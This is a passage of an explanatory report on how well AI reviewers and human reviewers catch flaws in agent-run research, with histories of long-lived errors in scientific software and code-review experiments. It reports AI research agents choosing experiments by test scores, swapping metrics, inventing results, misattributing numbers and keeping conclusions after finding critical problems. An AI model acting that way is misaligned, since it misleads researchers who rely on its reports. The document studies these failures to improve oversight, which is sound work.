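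To test how the systems chose metrics, the team defined two equally suitable versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colours. The team then added errors to the test labels that lowered one score more than the other, and checked whether the systems reported only the better one. It found no evidence that they did so deliberately. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which metric came first in the instructions. It reported only the shape metric in all 20 runs where that metric came first, and both metrics in 17 of the 20 runs where the colour metric came first. The AI Scientist-v2 often reported both, but in 16 of its 40 runs it replaced them with other measures, such as its training loss.

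The most serious flaw was choosing experiments by their test scores. In both systems, the language model that chooses which experiment to continue has access to the test results. The team took sets of five experiments that ranked the same on training, validation and test data. It then reversed only the test scores, so that the worst experiment on the training and validation data had the best test score. If the systems did not use the test scores, their choices would stay the same.

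| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the worst experiment had the highest test score, The AI Scientist-v2 picked it about half the time. The systems used the test data to choose between experiments, although they had not trained their models on it. Choosing this way can make the highest-scoring of 20 equally good methods look 2.4 points better than it is.

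Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI reviewer could detect the four flaws. They assembled 200 projects for each flaw, half of which contained it. Where the systems had produced too few examples, as with data leakage, the team planted the flaw by hand. The reviewer, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, received instructions on what to look for and either the paper alone or the paper with the trace logs and code. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

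| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Detection rate, with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection on test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

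The AI reviewer did no better than chance when given only the paper. Adding logs and code raised its accuracy to 74%, with the largest gain for data leakage, where the faulty split is visible in the code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated papers.

When flaws are uncommon, a reviewer with 74% accuracy can raise mostly false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a particular flaw, the AI reviewer, at its overall rates, would correctly flag about 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the 900 sound projects, so more than three quarters of its warnings would be false. The planted errors may have been easier to find than natural ones, because the team altered the logs to match the faulty code. Luo and colleagues caution that their method might miss flaws that leave no trace in the logs, and that two systems are too few to generalise from.

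### What newer agents get wrong

Two larger studies from 2026 suggest that newer agents still make some of these errors. Fei and colleagues collected 800 runs in which eight agent systems, using models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, attempted 100 research tasks from seven scientific domains. An AI reviewer with access to the code, logs and data checked the runs for 45 kinds of failure. It agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

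The AI reviewer found a mismatched metric in 68% of the runs and a difference between the code and the described method in 72%. In 69%, the agent had taken a shortcut such as testing its idea in a way that could not fail. Agents invented results much less often, in 3% to 36% of runs depending on the system. The more common failures occurred at similar rates across systems, which suggests that switching to another of these models would not have solved the problem.

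The strongest current models may be better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed 135 papers that nine agents had written as follow-ups to recent work in the computational and physical sciences. Only 21 had passed the original benchmark's integrity check: 11 of the 15 by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. Astra was also the AI reviewer for that check, so it was judging its own papers along with the others. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 repeat the check on 30 of the papers, it also ranked OpenAI's agents highest, but it passed 12 papers compared with Astra's 6, so the pass rates depend on which model does the checking.

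The pattern of failures in these papers differs from what Luo and colleagues found. The AI reviewer almost never recorded test-set leakage, and it recorded selective reporting in only 5% of the cases where it checked for it. The most common problem was a mismatch between the paper and the code, which it found in 52% of cases. Some mismatches were small, such as a paper that claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine. The rate of selective reporting may be low partly because the AI reviewer missed some instances, since InnovationEval's evaluators found the practice in other agents.

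Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked individual numbers by hand. Of the 53 numbers in their sample that lacked support for what the paper claimed, 47 did appear in the agent's files but referred to something else. One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that the baseline had achieved. Another reported a single seed's result as the average of three. A third presented 1.57 as a measure of computational overhead, but it was the number of seconds a step took. A reviewer who searches the files for such a number will find it, and has to trace it to the run that produced it to see the error.

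Agents also notice some of their own errors without acting on them. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the agent found a critical problem while reviewing its own work but still reported the same conclusion.

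## How long have errors survived in scientific software that experts trusted?

Errors in trusted scientific software have lasted from a few years to about two decades, in fields with many people who knew the methods well. The cases below date from before AI agents wrote much research code, so the people who missed these errors had not lost their skills to such agents. Deskilling is therefore only one possible explanation when a reviewer misses an error in an agent-run experiment.

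### False activity in brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records brain activity in tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels. If a researcher tests every voxel, some will appear active by chance, so many researchers look for clusters of neighbouring voxels. The software applies a threshold to each voxel and then tests whether any resulting cluster is larger than would be expected by chance.

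The answer depends on how similar the noise is in voxels at different distances from each other. The three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, modelled this similarity as falling off with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve that was the same throughout the brain. In real scans, it falls off more slowly at long distances and varies from place to place. Noise can therefore form larger clusters than the model predicts, which the researcher mistakes for brain activity.

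Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, exposed the problem using data that should contain no real effect. They analysed scans of 396 healthy people at rest as if the people had been doing a task, and also compared randomly drawn groups. A correct method would report a significant cluster in about 5% of these analyses. Across about 1.9 million analyses, the rate reached 60% for some combinations of settings with a lenient voxel threshold of p = 0.01. It was much lower at p = 0.001.

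The journal version of the study gave a worst case of 70%. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*, objected that this was the worst of more than 3,000 simulation results. They put the typical range at 15–40% for the lenient threshold and 5–15% for the strict one.

The theory behind the cluster test dates from 1994, so the problem had about 20 years to spread. Eklund and colleagues suggest that researchers had rarely tested the methods on real scans because scans are expensive to collect. By 2015, public archives of scans made such a test possible. Some experts already knew about the weakness. *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2016) calls the failure at lenient thresholds well known and consistent with the theory. Yet the lenient threshold was the default in FSL, and about 65% of the FSL studies in one review used it.

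The same tests led Eklund and colleagues to a separate bug in AFNI. Its program 3dClustSim simulates noise, smooths it and counts how often clusters of each size appear. While smoothing, it treated the space outside the simulated volume as zeros, which weakened the noise near the edges and distorted a later rescaling step. As a result, the program underestimated how large clusters could get by chance. The bug was 15 years old when the AFNI team fixed it in May 2015.

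Eklund and colleagues found the bug when they examined how AFNI worked, because it had higher false-positive rates than the other packages in some tests. In *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (2017), they wrote that they could never have identified the bug if AFNI's code had not been public. The bug did little harm. In their two examples, fixing it lowered the false-positive rate from 31.0% to 27.1% and from 11.5% to 8.6%. The wrong assumption about noise, which all three packages shared, mattered more.

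The published paper said that the results called some 40,000 fMRI studies into question. Thomas Nichols, one of its authors, regretted that number, which was an estimate of the whole fMRI literature. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, he calculated a new one from surveys of published papers:

40,000 papers × 80% with original data × 59% that corrected for multiple tests × 79% that used clusters ≈ 15,000

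About 24% of those, or roughly 3,500 papers, had used a threshold of 0.01 or more lenient and so had the severe form of the problem. The journal published a correction. Nichols also estimated that 13,000 papers had not corrected for multiple tests at all, which is usually worse than using a flawed correction.

Even the 3,500 papers are not necessarily wrong, because a strong effect survives a biased test. Discover (2016) pointed out that a 70% chance of at least one false cluster doesn't mean that 70% of clusters are false. *Which Findings from the Functional Neuromaging Literature Can We Trust?* (2016) re-examined the task studies that Eklund and colleagues had used and, judging by the expected share of false clusters, concluded that most of the originally significant ones were trustworthy.

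### Two errors in chemistry and biology

In 2014, Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published a method, with scripts, for identifying molecules. A chemist proposes a structure, calculates the signals it should give in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, and compares them with the measured signals. The scripts combined results from two kinds of output file. According to ChemistryViews, they relied on the operating system to list both kinds in the same order. Not every system does, so on some computers the scripts paired files that did not belong together but still finished and produced numbers.

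The error was found in 2019, five years after publication. Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, got different values when he checked his colleagues' calculations for compounds from cyanobacteria. His group found that the results depended on the operating system. In a test of four systems, Windows 10 and one version of macOS gave correct results, while Ubuntu and another version of macOS did not. The group reported the error in *Characterization of Leptazolines A-D* (Bhandari Neupane, Neupane and colleagues, 2019). The group's corrected scripts sort the files themselves and warn the user of possible problems.

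According to Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*, 158 other studies had cited the 2014 paper. Some had not used the scripts, and those that had may have run them on a system that gave correct results. Nobody can tell from most of the papers whether the errors affected their results, because chemists rarely report their operating system.

The second error caused more visible damage. In 2001, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published the structure of a bacterial transporter, a type of protein involved in antibiotic resistance. The group's own software, which turned X-ray data into a structure, had switched some of the data and produced a mirror image of the correct arrangement. Chang attributed the error to about ten lines of code. Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio* reports that the group retracted five papers with 729 citations in total.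 Chang said he had not questioned the software's output at the time.

Other experts had doubts. Biochemical data on related proteins pointed to a different structure, and Christopher Higgins, who studied these transporters, said his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". The proof came in September 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a detailed structure of a related transporter that was incompatible with Chang's.

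During those five years, the wrong structures also counted as evidence against correct results. *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007) describes scientists who could not publish findings that contradicted the structures, and one whose grant application failed for the same reason. Chang's group never released the faulty code. The GitHub list *errors due to research software* notes that the crystallographer Brian Matthews questioned whether the software error fully explained the wrong structures.

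### Gene names that Excel turns into dates

Excel converts some gene names into dates when a researcher opens or pastes a list. For example, MARCH1 and MARC1 are different genes, but both become 1 March, so the researcher can't always recover the original name from the date alone.

*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* describes a scan of Excel files attached to papers from 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. The team wrote a program to look for gene names that Excel had converted, and opened each suspect file to confirm the error. They found errors in 704 of 3,597 papers with gene lists, or 19.6%. More prestigious journals tended to have higher error rates, and in *Nature* more than 20% of papers with gene lists contained errors.

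The journal *BMC Bioinformatics* had published a warning about the problem before the 2016 scan. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, checked whether publicity from that scan had helped. They found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers from 2014 to 2020 (30.9%), with no sign of a decline after 2016. Their program also recognised dates that Excel had stored as five-digit numbers, so the increase over the 2016 scan's percentage does not show that researchers had become more careless. In a smaller check of files published in June 2022, *Gene Updater* found date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene names.

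These errors are in supplementary files, so many probably did not change the papers' conclusions, but they can still harm later work that reuses the gene lists. Finding them takes no biological judgement, since any date in a column of gene names is wrong.

### Two errors in machine-learning code

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, can load training data with several worker processes at once. Researchers often have each worker randomly change its examples, such as by cropping an image, so that the model sees more variety. PyTorch seeds its own random number generator differently in each worker. But if the code generates random numbers with NumPy, a separate library, the workers may all start from the same state and produce the same sequence.

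*tips on randomness of pytorch* (2020) demonstrates the fault with a short program in which two workers each draw random numbers from 0 to 9. The workers should draw independently, but they draw the same numbers, and the output is 6, 6, 4, 4. In a real experiment with four workers, each random number would be used for four examples, making the training data less varied than the researcher intended.

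In an April 2021 post circulated by PyCoder's Weekly, Tanel Pärnamaa described the fault as a bug that plagued thousands of open-source projects. One example was the official code for MelGAN, an audio model presented at NeurIPS. The code changed the loudness of each recording by a random factor, but every worker process used the same factors. Pärnamaa wrote that such repetition sometimes hardly affects the final model and sometimes makes it much worse.

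People had known about this fault for at least a year. In May 2020, a developer called it a known issue in reply to a bug report, which Lightrun reproduces, and gave a fix of a few lines. PyTorch also added a warning to its documentation, and a user quotes that warning in *Dataloaders multiprocess with torch.manual_seed*. For that reason, some people don't regard it as a bug, and *the quest for prng* argues that it is a feature and that users should set the seeds themselves. The same post quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called it a very common and subtle bug and said that bugs in deep learning "silently make results slightly worse". A researcher who gets a slightly worse model has no obvious reason to suspect the random numbers.

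The other error was in gradient accumulation, a way to save memory during training. Training code normally processes a batch of examples, calculates the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its answers are) and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that loss. If a batch of 32 examples doesn't fit in memory, the code can process four batches of 8, add up the adjustments and apply them together. The result should be the same as with one batch of 32.

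For a language model, the loss is an average over tokens, which are words or parts of words. The faulty code averaged the loss within each small batch and then took the average of those averages. That gives the right answer only if every small batch contains the same number of tokens. Suppose one small batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1.0:

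Correct loss = (100 × 2.0 + 900 × 1.0) / 1,000 = 1.1

Faulty loss = (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5

In the faulty version, each token in the first batch has nine times as much influence on training as a token in the second. Training still works, but the model learns too much from short texts.

In October 2024, Unsloth, a company that makes training software, announced a fix for an error in gradient accumulation. Its *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) claimed that the error affected everyone who trained such models. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024) likewise says that most training frameworks had critical issues with gradient accumulation. Neither claim shows how much worse the resulting models were. A summary by Plushcap says that someone first identified the problem in 2021, about three years before the fix.

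The error showed up when people compared training runs with and without gradient accumulation. The losses should have matched but did not, according to Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), which covers the company's own training library. Two undated forum discussions show how easily people could have dismissed the clues. In *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user got first losses of 4.0953 and 4.0978, a difference of only 0.06%, from two settings that should have been equivalent. In *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, another user read the code and asked whether the averaging was wrong. Someone replied that the loss was already an average and so hardly depended on batch size. That is true when the small batches contain equal numbers of tokens, but the error arose when the numbers differed.

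### How people found the errors

| Error | Time before discovery or wide publicity | Possible reach | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI cluster assumption | About 20 years | About 15,000 papers, 3,500 of them with lenient thresholds | Analyses of scans with no real effect |
| AFNI bug | 15 years | AFNI studies that used 3dClustSim | The same analyses, then a reading of the code |
| NMR scripts | 5 years | Some of 158 citing studies | A rerun on another computer |
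| Protein structures | 5 years | Five retracted papers with 729 citations | Another group's structure of a related protein |
| Gene names | Still common in 2022, despite warnings | 20–31% of papers with Excel gene lists | An automated scan |
| Repeated random numbers | At least a year after developers knew of it | Thousands of projects, by one claim | Looking at the workers' output |
| Gradient accumulation | About 3 years | Most training frameworks, by one claim | Two settings that should have agreed |

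Reading code played a smaller part in finding these errors than one might expect. The AFNI bug is the clearest example of an error found that way, but Eklund and colleagues knew which program to read because their tests had given odd results. The forum user who read the gradient-accumulation code came close to finding the error, but received a reassuring answer and may have accepted it.

Known-answer tests, which check the software's output on a problem whose solution is known, were more productive. The resting scans are one example, because the true number of group differences was zero. The comparison of training runs is similar because the loss had to be the same in both runs, although nobody knew what it should be. Researchers can run these tests without suspecting a particular line of code.

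Rerunning the NMR scripts exposed their error only because the rerun used a different system. A new, independent experiment on a related protein exposed the error in Chang's structures, but it took far more work than rewriting the software would have.

Once someone has designed a test, others can often carry it out by following a procedure, such as running the software on data with no effect, repeating a calculation on another operating system, comparing two settings or searching a spreadsheet for dates. These checks take little hands-on skill, and a computer can do most of the work. Designing the test is harder, because someone had to realise that resting scans could serve as data with no effect, or that unequal text lengths would make an average wrong even though it looked correct.

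Finding the cause also took skill. Eklund and colleagues had to understand how 3dClustSim simulated noise before they could see what was wrong at the edges, and the Hawaiʻi group had to trace mismatched numbers to the order of files. Bainbridge expected operators to lose this kind of diagnostic skill through lack of practice. A reviewer who had lost it could still run a standard test and learn that something was wrong, but might not be able to identify the cause.

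Expert judgement without a test had mixed results. Higgins's doubts about Chang's structures were correct, but they changed little until another structure was available for comparison. Warnings about lenient fMRI thresholds, gene names and NumPy seeds were also correct, but they did not stop people from repeating the mistakes. For these errors, a safer default or an automatic check could have helped people who had never read the warning.

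### Found errors are a biased sample

It would be a mistake to treat these cases as typical. People find an error when it leads to a contradiction that someone notices, so errors with believable results are less likely to appear in any list. A formula by the researcher David Soergel, which Techdirt's *Frequent Errors In Scientific Software May Undermine Many Published Results* reproduces, includes this effect:

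Errors per run = lines of code × share of lines executed × chance of an error per line × chance that the error matters × chance that the wrong result looks plausible

Soergel estimated that a typical medium-sized bioinformatics analysis contains two errors that change its output, and concluded that a wrong result was practically certain. That conclusion is a little too strong even if his inputs are right. If errors occur independently and average two per analysis, about 14% of analyses would have none (e⁻² ≈ 0.14). His inputs are also rough estimates, and one is especially hard to measure because it concerns errors that nobody noticed.

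An invented example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose that 200 errors have changed published results, and that people find 80% of the 100 errors whose results look implausible but only 10% of the 100 whose results look plausible. Then 80 of the 90 errors they find (89%) gave implausible results, while 90 of the 110 they miss (82%) gave plausible ones. Anyone who studied only the found errors would conclude that software errors usually produce implausible results.

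The lifetimes in the table are also biased, in both directions. Errors that a colleague catches within a week rarely become the subject of a paper, so the documented cases probably lasted longer than most. But errors that have lasted even longer may still be undiscovered. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate what proportion of errors experts miss.

Most of the programs also had many users. People used AFNI, PyTorch and the NMR scripts with different data, on different computers and with different reasons to look closely, so each user was another chance to find the error. The code for an agent-run experiment may be used only for that experiment, so if its reviewer misses an error, there may be no other user to find it.

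## How many bugs do people find when they review code?

In experiments with planted bugs, experienced developers find about half of them, even in short programs. Unlike with the error histories, researchers know how many bugs there are, so they can calculate the detection rate, which is the share of the bugs that a reviewer reports. They can also count false alarms, where a reviewer reports a bug that isn't there.

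### Reviews without AI

Code review began as formal inspection, with set roles and meetings. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) recounts a study of an IBM system in which inspection found 38 defects per thousand lines of code and unit tests found 8. Inspection therefore found 82% of the known defects. Its true detection rate was lower if some defects were never found. With 20 such defects per thousand lines, for example, the rate would have been 38/66, or 58%.

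*An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) had teams of one to four people review code with planted defects, and measured both the share of defects they found and their false alarms. Many later experiments have measured only the share found.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each. The participants did not know that the team had planted two bugs. According to one file's documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get a discount, but the code left out level 2. In another file, a missing "break" statement made the program add a second surcharge to UK deliveries.

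Fifty-two participants (49%) found the discount bug and 50 (47%) found the delivery bug. Only 26, about a quarter, found both and so would have made the code correct, while 30 found neither. Rates in everyday work may be lower, because the team excluded people who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the task.

The order of the files also affected whether people found bugs. When the discount bug was in the first file, 61% of participants found it, compared with 36% when it was in the last. The difference was smaller for the delivery bug (52% and 43%) and could be due to chance. People kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, but about three quarters thought the position of the bugs had not affected their results. Popular review tools list files alphabetically, so a reviewer's chance of finding a bug may depend partly on the file's name.

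If two people from this group had reviewed the code independently, the chance that at least one of them found the discount bug would have been 1 − 0.51², or 74%, compared with 49% for one reviewer. The gain would be smaller if the second person mostly read the first person's comments.

Evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps reviewers find bugs. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* reports that Porter and colleagues found reviewers' expertise to be the best predictor of how many defects they found, while changes to the review process made almost no difference. If that holds for experiments run by agents, reviewers who lose their skills would find fewer bugs. But in the study by Fregnan and colleagues, years of experience did not predict whether reviewers found the two bugs. Those bugs required little specialist knowledge, and years of experience may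 be a poor measure of expertise.

### Reviews with an AI's comments at hand

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI-written review helps people find more issues. They recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience and planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, such as a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe. Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. They either worked alone, started from a review written by GPT-4, or started from a review that listed every planted issue and that the team presented as AI-generated.

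Developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues both when working alone and when given GPT-4's review, even though the review already listed 42% of them on average. With the review, they reported more issues in total (11.8 per review, compared with 7.7), but the additional ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity on a scale from 1 to 3, and the planted issues averaged 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the other issues GPT-4 had raised. GPT-4 missed some serious bugs, including one in a number converter that used base 8 instead of 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

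The AI review seems to have narrowed the developers' search. Of the 11.8 issues they reported on average, 7.1 came from GPT-4's list, so they added only 4.7 of their own. Developers who worked without GPT-4's review commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who had it. The review also didn't save time, because people had to read its comments and check them against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own.

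The experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit or harm. The study's statistical model estimates that GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue (−0.004 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.351). The 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about double, so someone who finds 50% of issues alone could find anywhere from 33% to 66% with GPT-4's review.

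Most of the planted issues were also maintainability problems, such as duplicated code, and did not make the program give wrong answers. The median of 50% therefore doesn't show how often people catch functional bugs, which a reviewer of an experiment most needs to find. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) lists functional bugs among the most frequently reported problems in such code.

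However, Fregnan and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which reviewers who saw an existing comment about one bug did not overlook other kinds of bug. The comment also reminded them to look for problems they did not usually check for. A single comment may work as a hint, while a full review may make reviewers think someone has already searched for bugs.

OpenAI had more success using AI to help people check ChatGPT's answers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example.

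Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than the contractors did, even though the way the bugs were selected made the test harder for AI. The people inserting a bug had to check that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' poor results mainly to their shorter reviews. They also thought the contractors sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular software library, and that some bugs were hard to spot.

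Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than they did alone, and caught about as many bugs as AI critics did alone. They also removed some of the AI's mistakes. Contractors working alone reported the fewest invented bugs and trivial complaints, AI critics reported the most, and contractors using CriticGPT fell in between. Those using CriticGPT often deleted its comments but less often added their own.

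The two studies' results are consistent. In both, people with AI help found about as many issues as the AI alone or people alone, whichever found more. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers working alone found more of the planted issues than GPT-4's reviews listed, whereas OpenAI's critics found more than the contractors did. In Tufano's third condition, where the review listed every planted issue, developers usually reported all of them.

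Models have also improved a great deal since the experiment with GPT-4, so that experiment probably understates how much current AI reviews would help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the best AI reviewer working alone named 71.9% of known bugs within its first five comments. But if human reviewers mainly confirm or delete what the AI has written, they will tend to miss whatever it misses.

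Developers may still prefer to see the AI's comments first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers tried one tool that reviewed the code in advance and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the advance review, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The trial measured what developers liked, which can differ from what helps them find bugs.

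### Code that people believe an AI wrote

People may also read code differently when they know that an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the original code before October 2021, but the team labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Other participants saw the same passages without a label, so any difference had to come from the label, not the code.

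Participants spent longer looking at AI-labelled code. For a six-line passage, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15. For a more complex 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. The label did not change how far their eyes jumped between points, which the team used to measure how closely they were reading. Many participants said they had reviewed AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but by this measure they had not read it in more detail.

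Twelve of the 32 also described using different criteria for labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected few logical errors and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. Fourteen used the prompt, either to understand the code or to check whether it did what the prompt specified. Checking code against the prompt is useful for an agent-run experiment, where the code may be correct but test something different from what was requested.

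The team planted faults in all four files but did not score whether anyone found them, and told participants that it would not assess their performance. The study therefore can't show whether the extra time helped people find more faults. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked at buggy code for longer also found more bugs, but that correlation doesn't show that adding a label would help people find more. A label may also attract less attention when an agent has written the whole project and every passage carries one.

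### What agents' pull requests can and can't show

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is an observational study of 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each conversation concerned a specific block of changed code. In 6,519 of them, a person started the review of an agent's pull request, and in 116,874 a person started the review of a human's.

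Conversations about agents' code went through 11.8% more rounds of comments than conversations about human-written code. Reviewers may have been more careful with agents' code or found more wrong with it, the code may have been harder to understand, or the agents may have responded badly to the first comment. The comparison is also imprecise because the study classified code by the account that submitted it, so code that a developer produced with an AI tool and submitted personally counted as human-written.

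These data include the comments reviewers made but not the bugs they missed, so we can't calculate a detection rate from them. Suppose reviewers in each of two projects report ten bugs. If the first project had 12 bugs and the second had 40, the detection rates are 83% and 25%, but the review records look the same. For the same reason, the falling number of comments per line in AI projects doesn't show whether the detection rate has changed.

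The data also leave out code that nobody commented on, which is most code. In Fregnan and colleagues' separate sample of 219,476 pull requests to popular Java projects, only 26,685 (12%) received a review comment from a person. The other 88% may have had no bugs, or their reviewers may have missed some.

Researchers can learn about some of the bugs that reviewers missed by waiting for people to find them. Yang and colleagues took bugs that developers had fixed after merging and traced them to the pull requests that introduced them, which showed that the bugs had passed the original review. They also collected bugs that reviewers had caught before merging. However, they sampled the two groups separately, so we can't use the group sizes to calculate what share of bugs reviewers caught. Even a complete count of known bugs would leave out those that nobody has found yet, as the IBM figure did.

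### Bugs that no single passage reveals

Reviewers can see some bugs in the changed lines. They can find others, which software researchers call delocalized defects, only by combining information from several places. The experiments that planted defects mostly tested the first kind.

| Study | Code under review | Planted defects | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fregnan and colleagues | Five Java files of 44–63 lines | Missing condition, missing "break" | 49% and 47% | Not among the outcomes |
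| Tufano and colleagues, without AI | Programs of 75–528 lines | Mostly maintainability issues, some bugs | Median 50% | No separate count |
| Tufano and colleagues, with GPT-4's review | The same programs | The same issues | Median 50% | No separate count |
| McAleese and colleagues, without AI | Short pieces of ChatGPT's code | Subtle bugs | Well below the AI critics | Fewest |
| McAleese and colleagues, with CriticGPT | Short pieces of ChatGPT's code | Subtle bugs | Similar to AI critics alone | More than people alone, fewer than AI alone |
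| Khojah and colleagues | Four Python files of about 77 lines | Faults and poor style | Not scored | Not scored |

To keep the code simple, Fregnan and colleagues avoided connections between the two files with bugs, and Khojah and colleagues removed code that depended on other files. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can be spread across many lines of a program, but they did not investigate such bugs.

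Some defects are delocalized, meaning that a reviewer has to combine information from different parts of the code to find them. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli report an experiment with 50 participants. People with a larger working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, were better at finding delocalized defects, but working memory was only weakly related to finding other kinds. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that the experiment also found evidence of worse performance on larger and more complex changes. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers also have more trouble with bugs that require reasoning across a project.

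Many flaws in agent-run experiments are of this kind. A reviewer may notice that a script copies examples before splitting the data if the two steps are close together. But the final script won't show selection on test scores or unequal tuning. In Fei and colleagues' quantum-computing task, the search never ran, and a reviewer had to know how the evaluation called the program to see that.

An illegitimate feature, such as the blood-pressure drugs in Kapoor and Narayanan's example, can be visible on a single line of code and still look harmless to someone who doesn't know the subject.

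### From ordinary software to research code

None of these studies had people review code for machine-learning experiments. Luo and colleagues planted flaws in such projects, but their reviewer was an AI. The detection rate of about 50% is therefore only a rough guide to research code, and there are reasons to expect both lower and higher rates there.

Reviewers could check the discount bug against a comment a few lines above it and the hexadecimal converter against a known value, but a machine-learning experiment's result usually has no such reference. Changes in practice can also be much larger than those in the review studies. In June 2026, the average pull request without detected AI use in Bodkin and colleagues' sample was more than twice the size of the whole change in the study by Fregnan and colleagues.

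On the other hand, researchers know their own field, whereas OpenAI's contractors sometimes lacked the knowledge they needed. Researchers also have more time, and they can read trace logs and rerun the experiment. If they suspect something, these advantages should help most with flaws that are hard to see in the code.

The clearest evidence about research code is on whether anyone reads it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One AI reviewer found a possible bug in a paper's code. The scientist assessing that review commented that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out", and that the paper's core data were basically wrong if the AI had read the code correctly. In another case, a check of the code confirmed an AI reviewer's claim of data leakage.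 Some scientists did not read the code by hand even when assessing such claims, and one mentioned using Claude Code to check a finding.

These are individual comments, so they don't show how often reviewers leave code unopened. But they point to a step that the experiments skipped by giving people code and asking them to review it:

Detection rate in practice = share of bugs in code that someone reads × detection rate when they read it

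If people read the code containing half of the bugs and catch half of those, they find a quarter of the total. Reviewers may catch a few more without opening the code, from an odd result or a rerun.

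## How many flaws do people find in papers and data analyses?

On average, peer reviewers report about a third or fewer of the major errors that researchers plant in manuscripts. That is less than the roughly one half found in the code-review experiments, but peer reviewers usually have only the text. People don't necessarily do better when they have the data and code as well. In a large experiment that provided both, teams of researchers missed most of the known errors.

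### Planted errors in medical manuscripts

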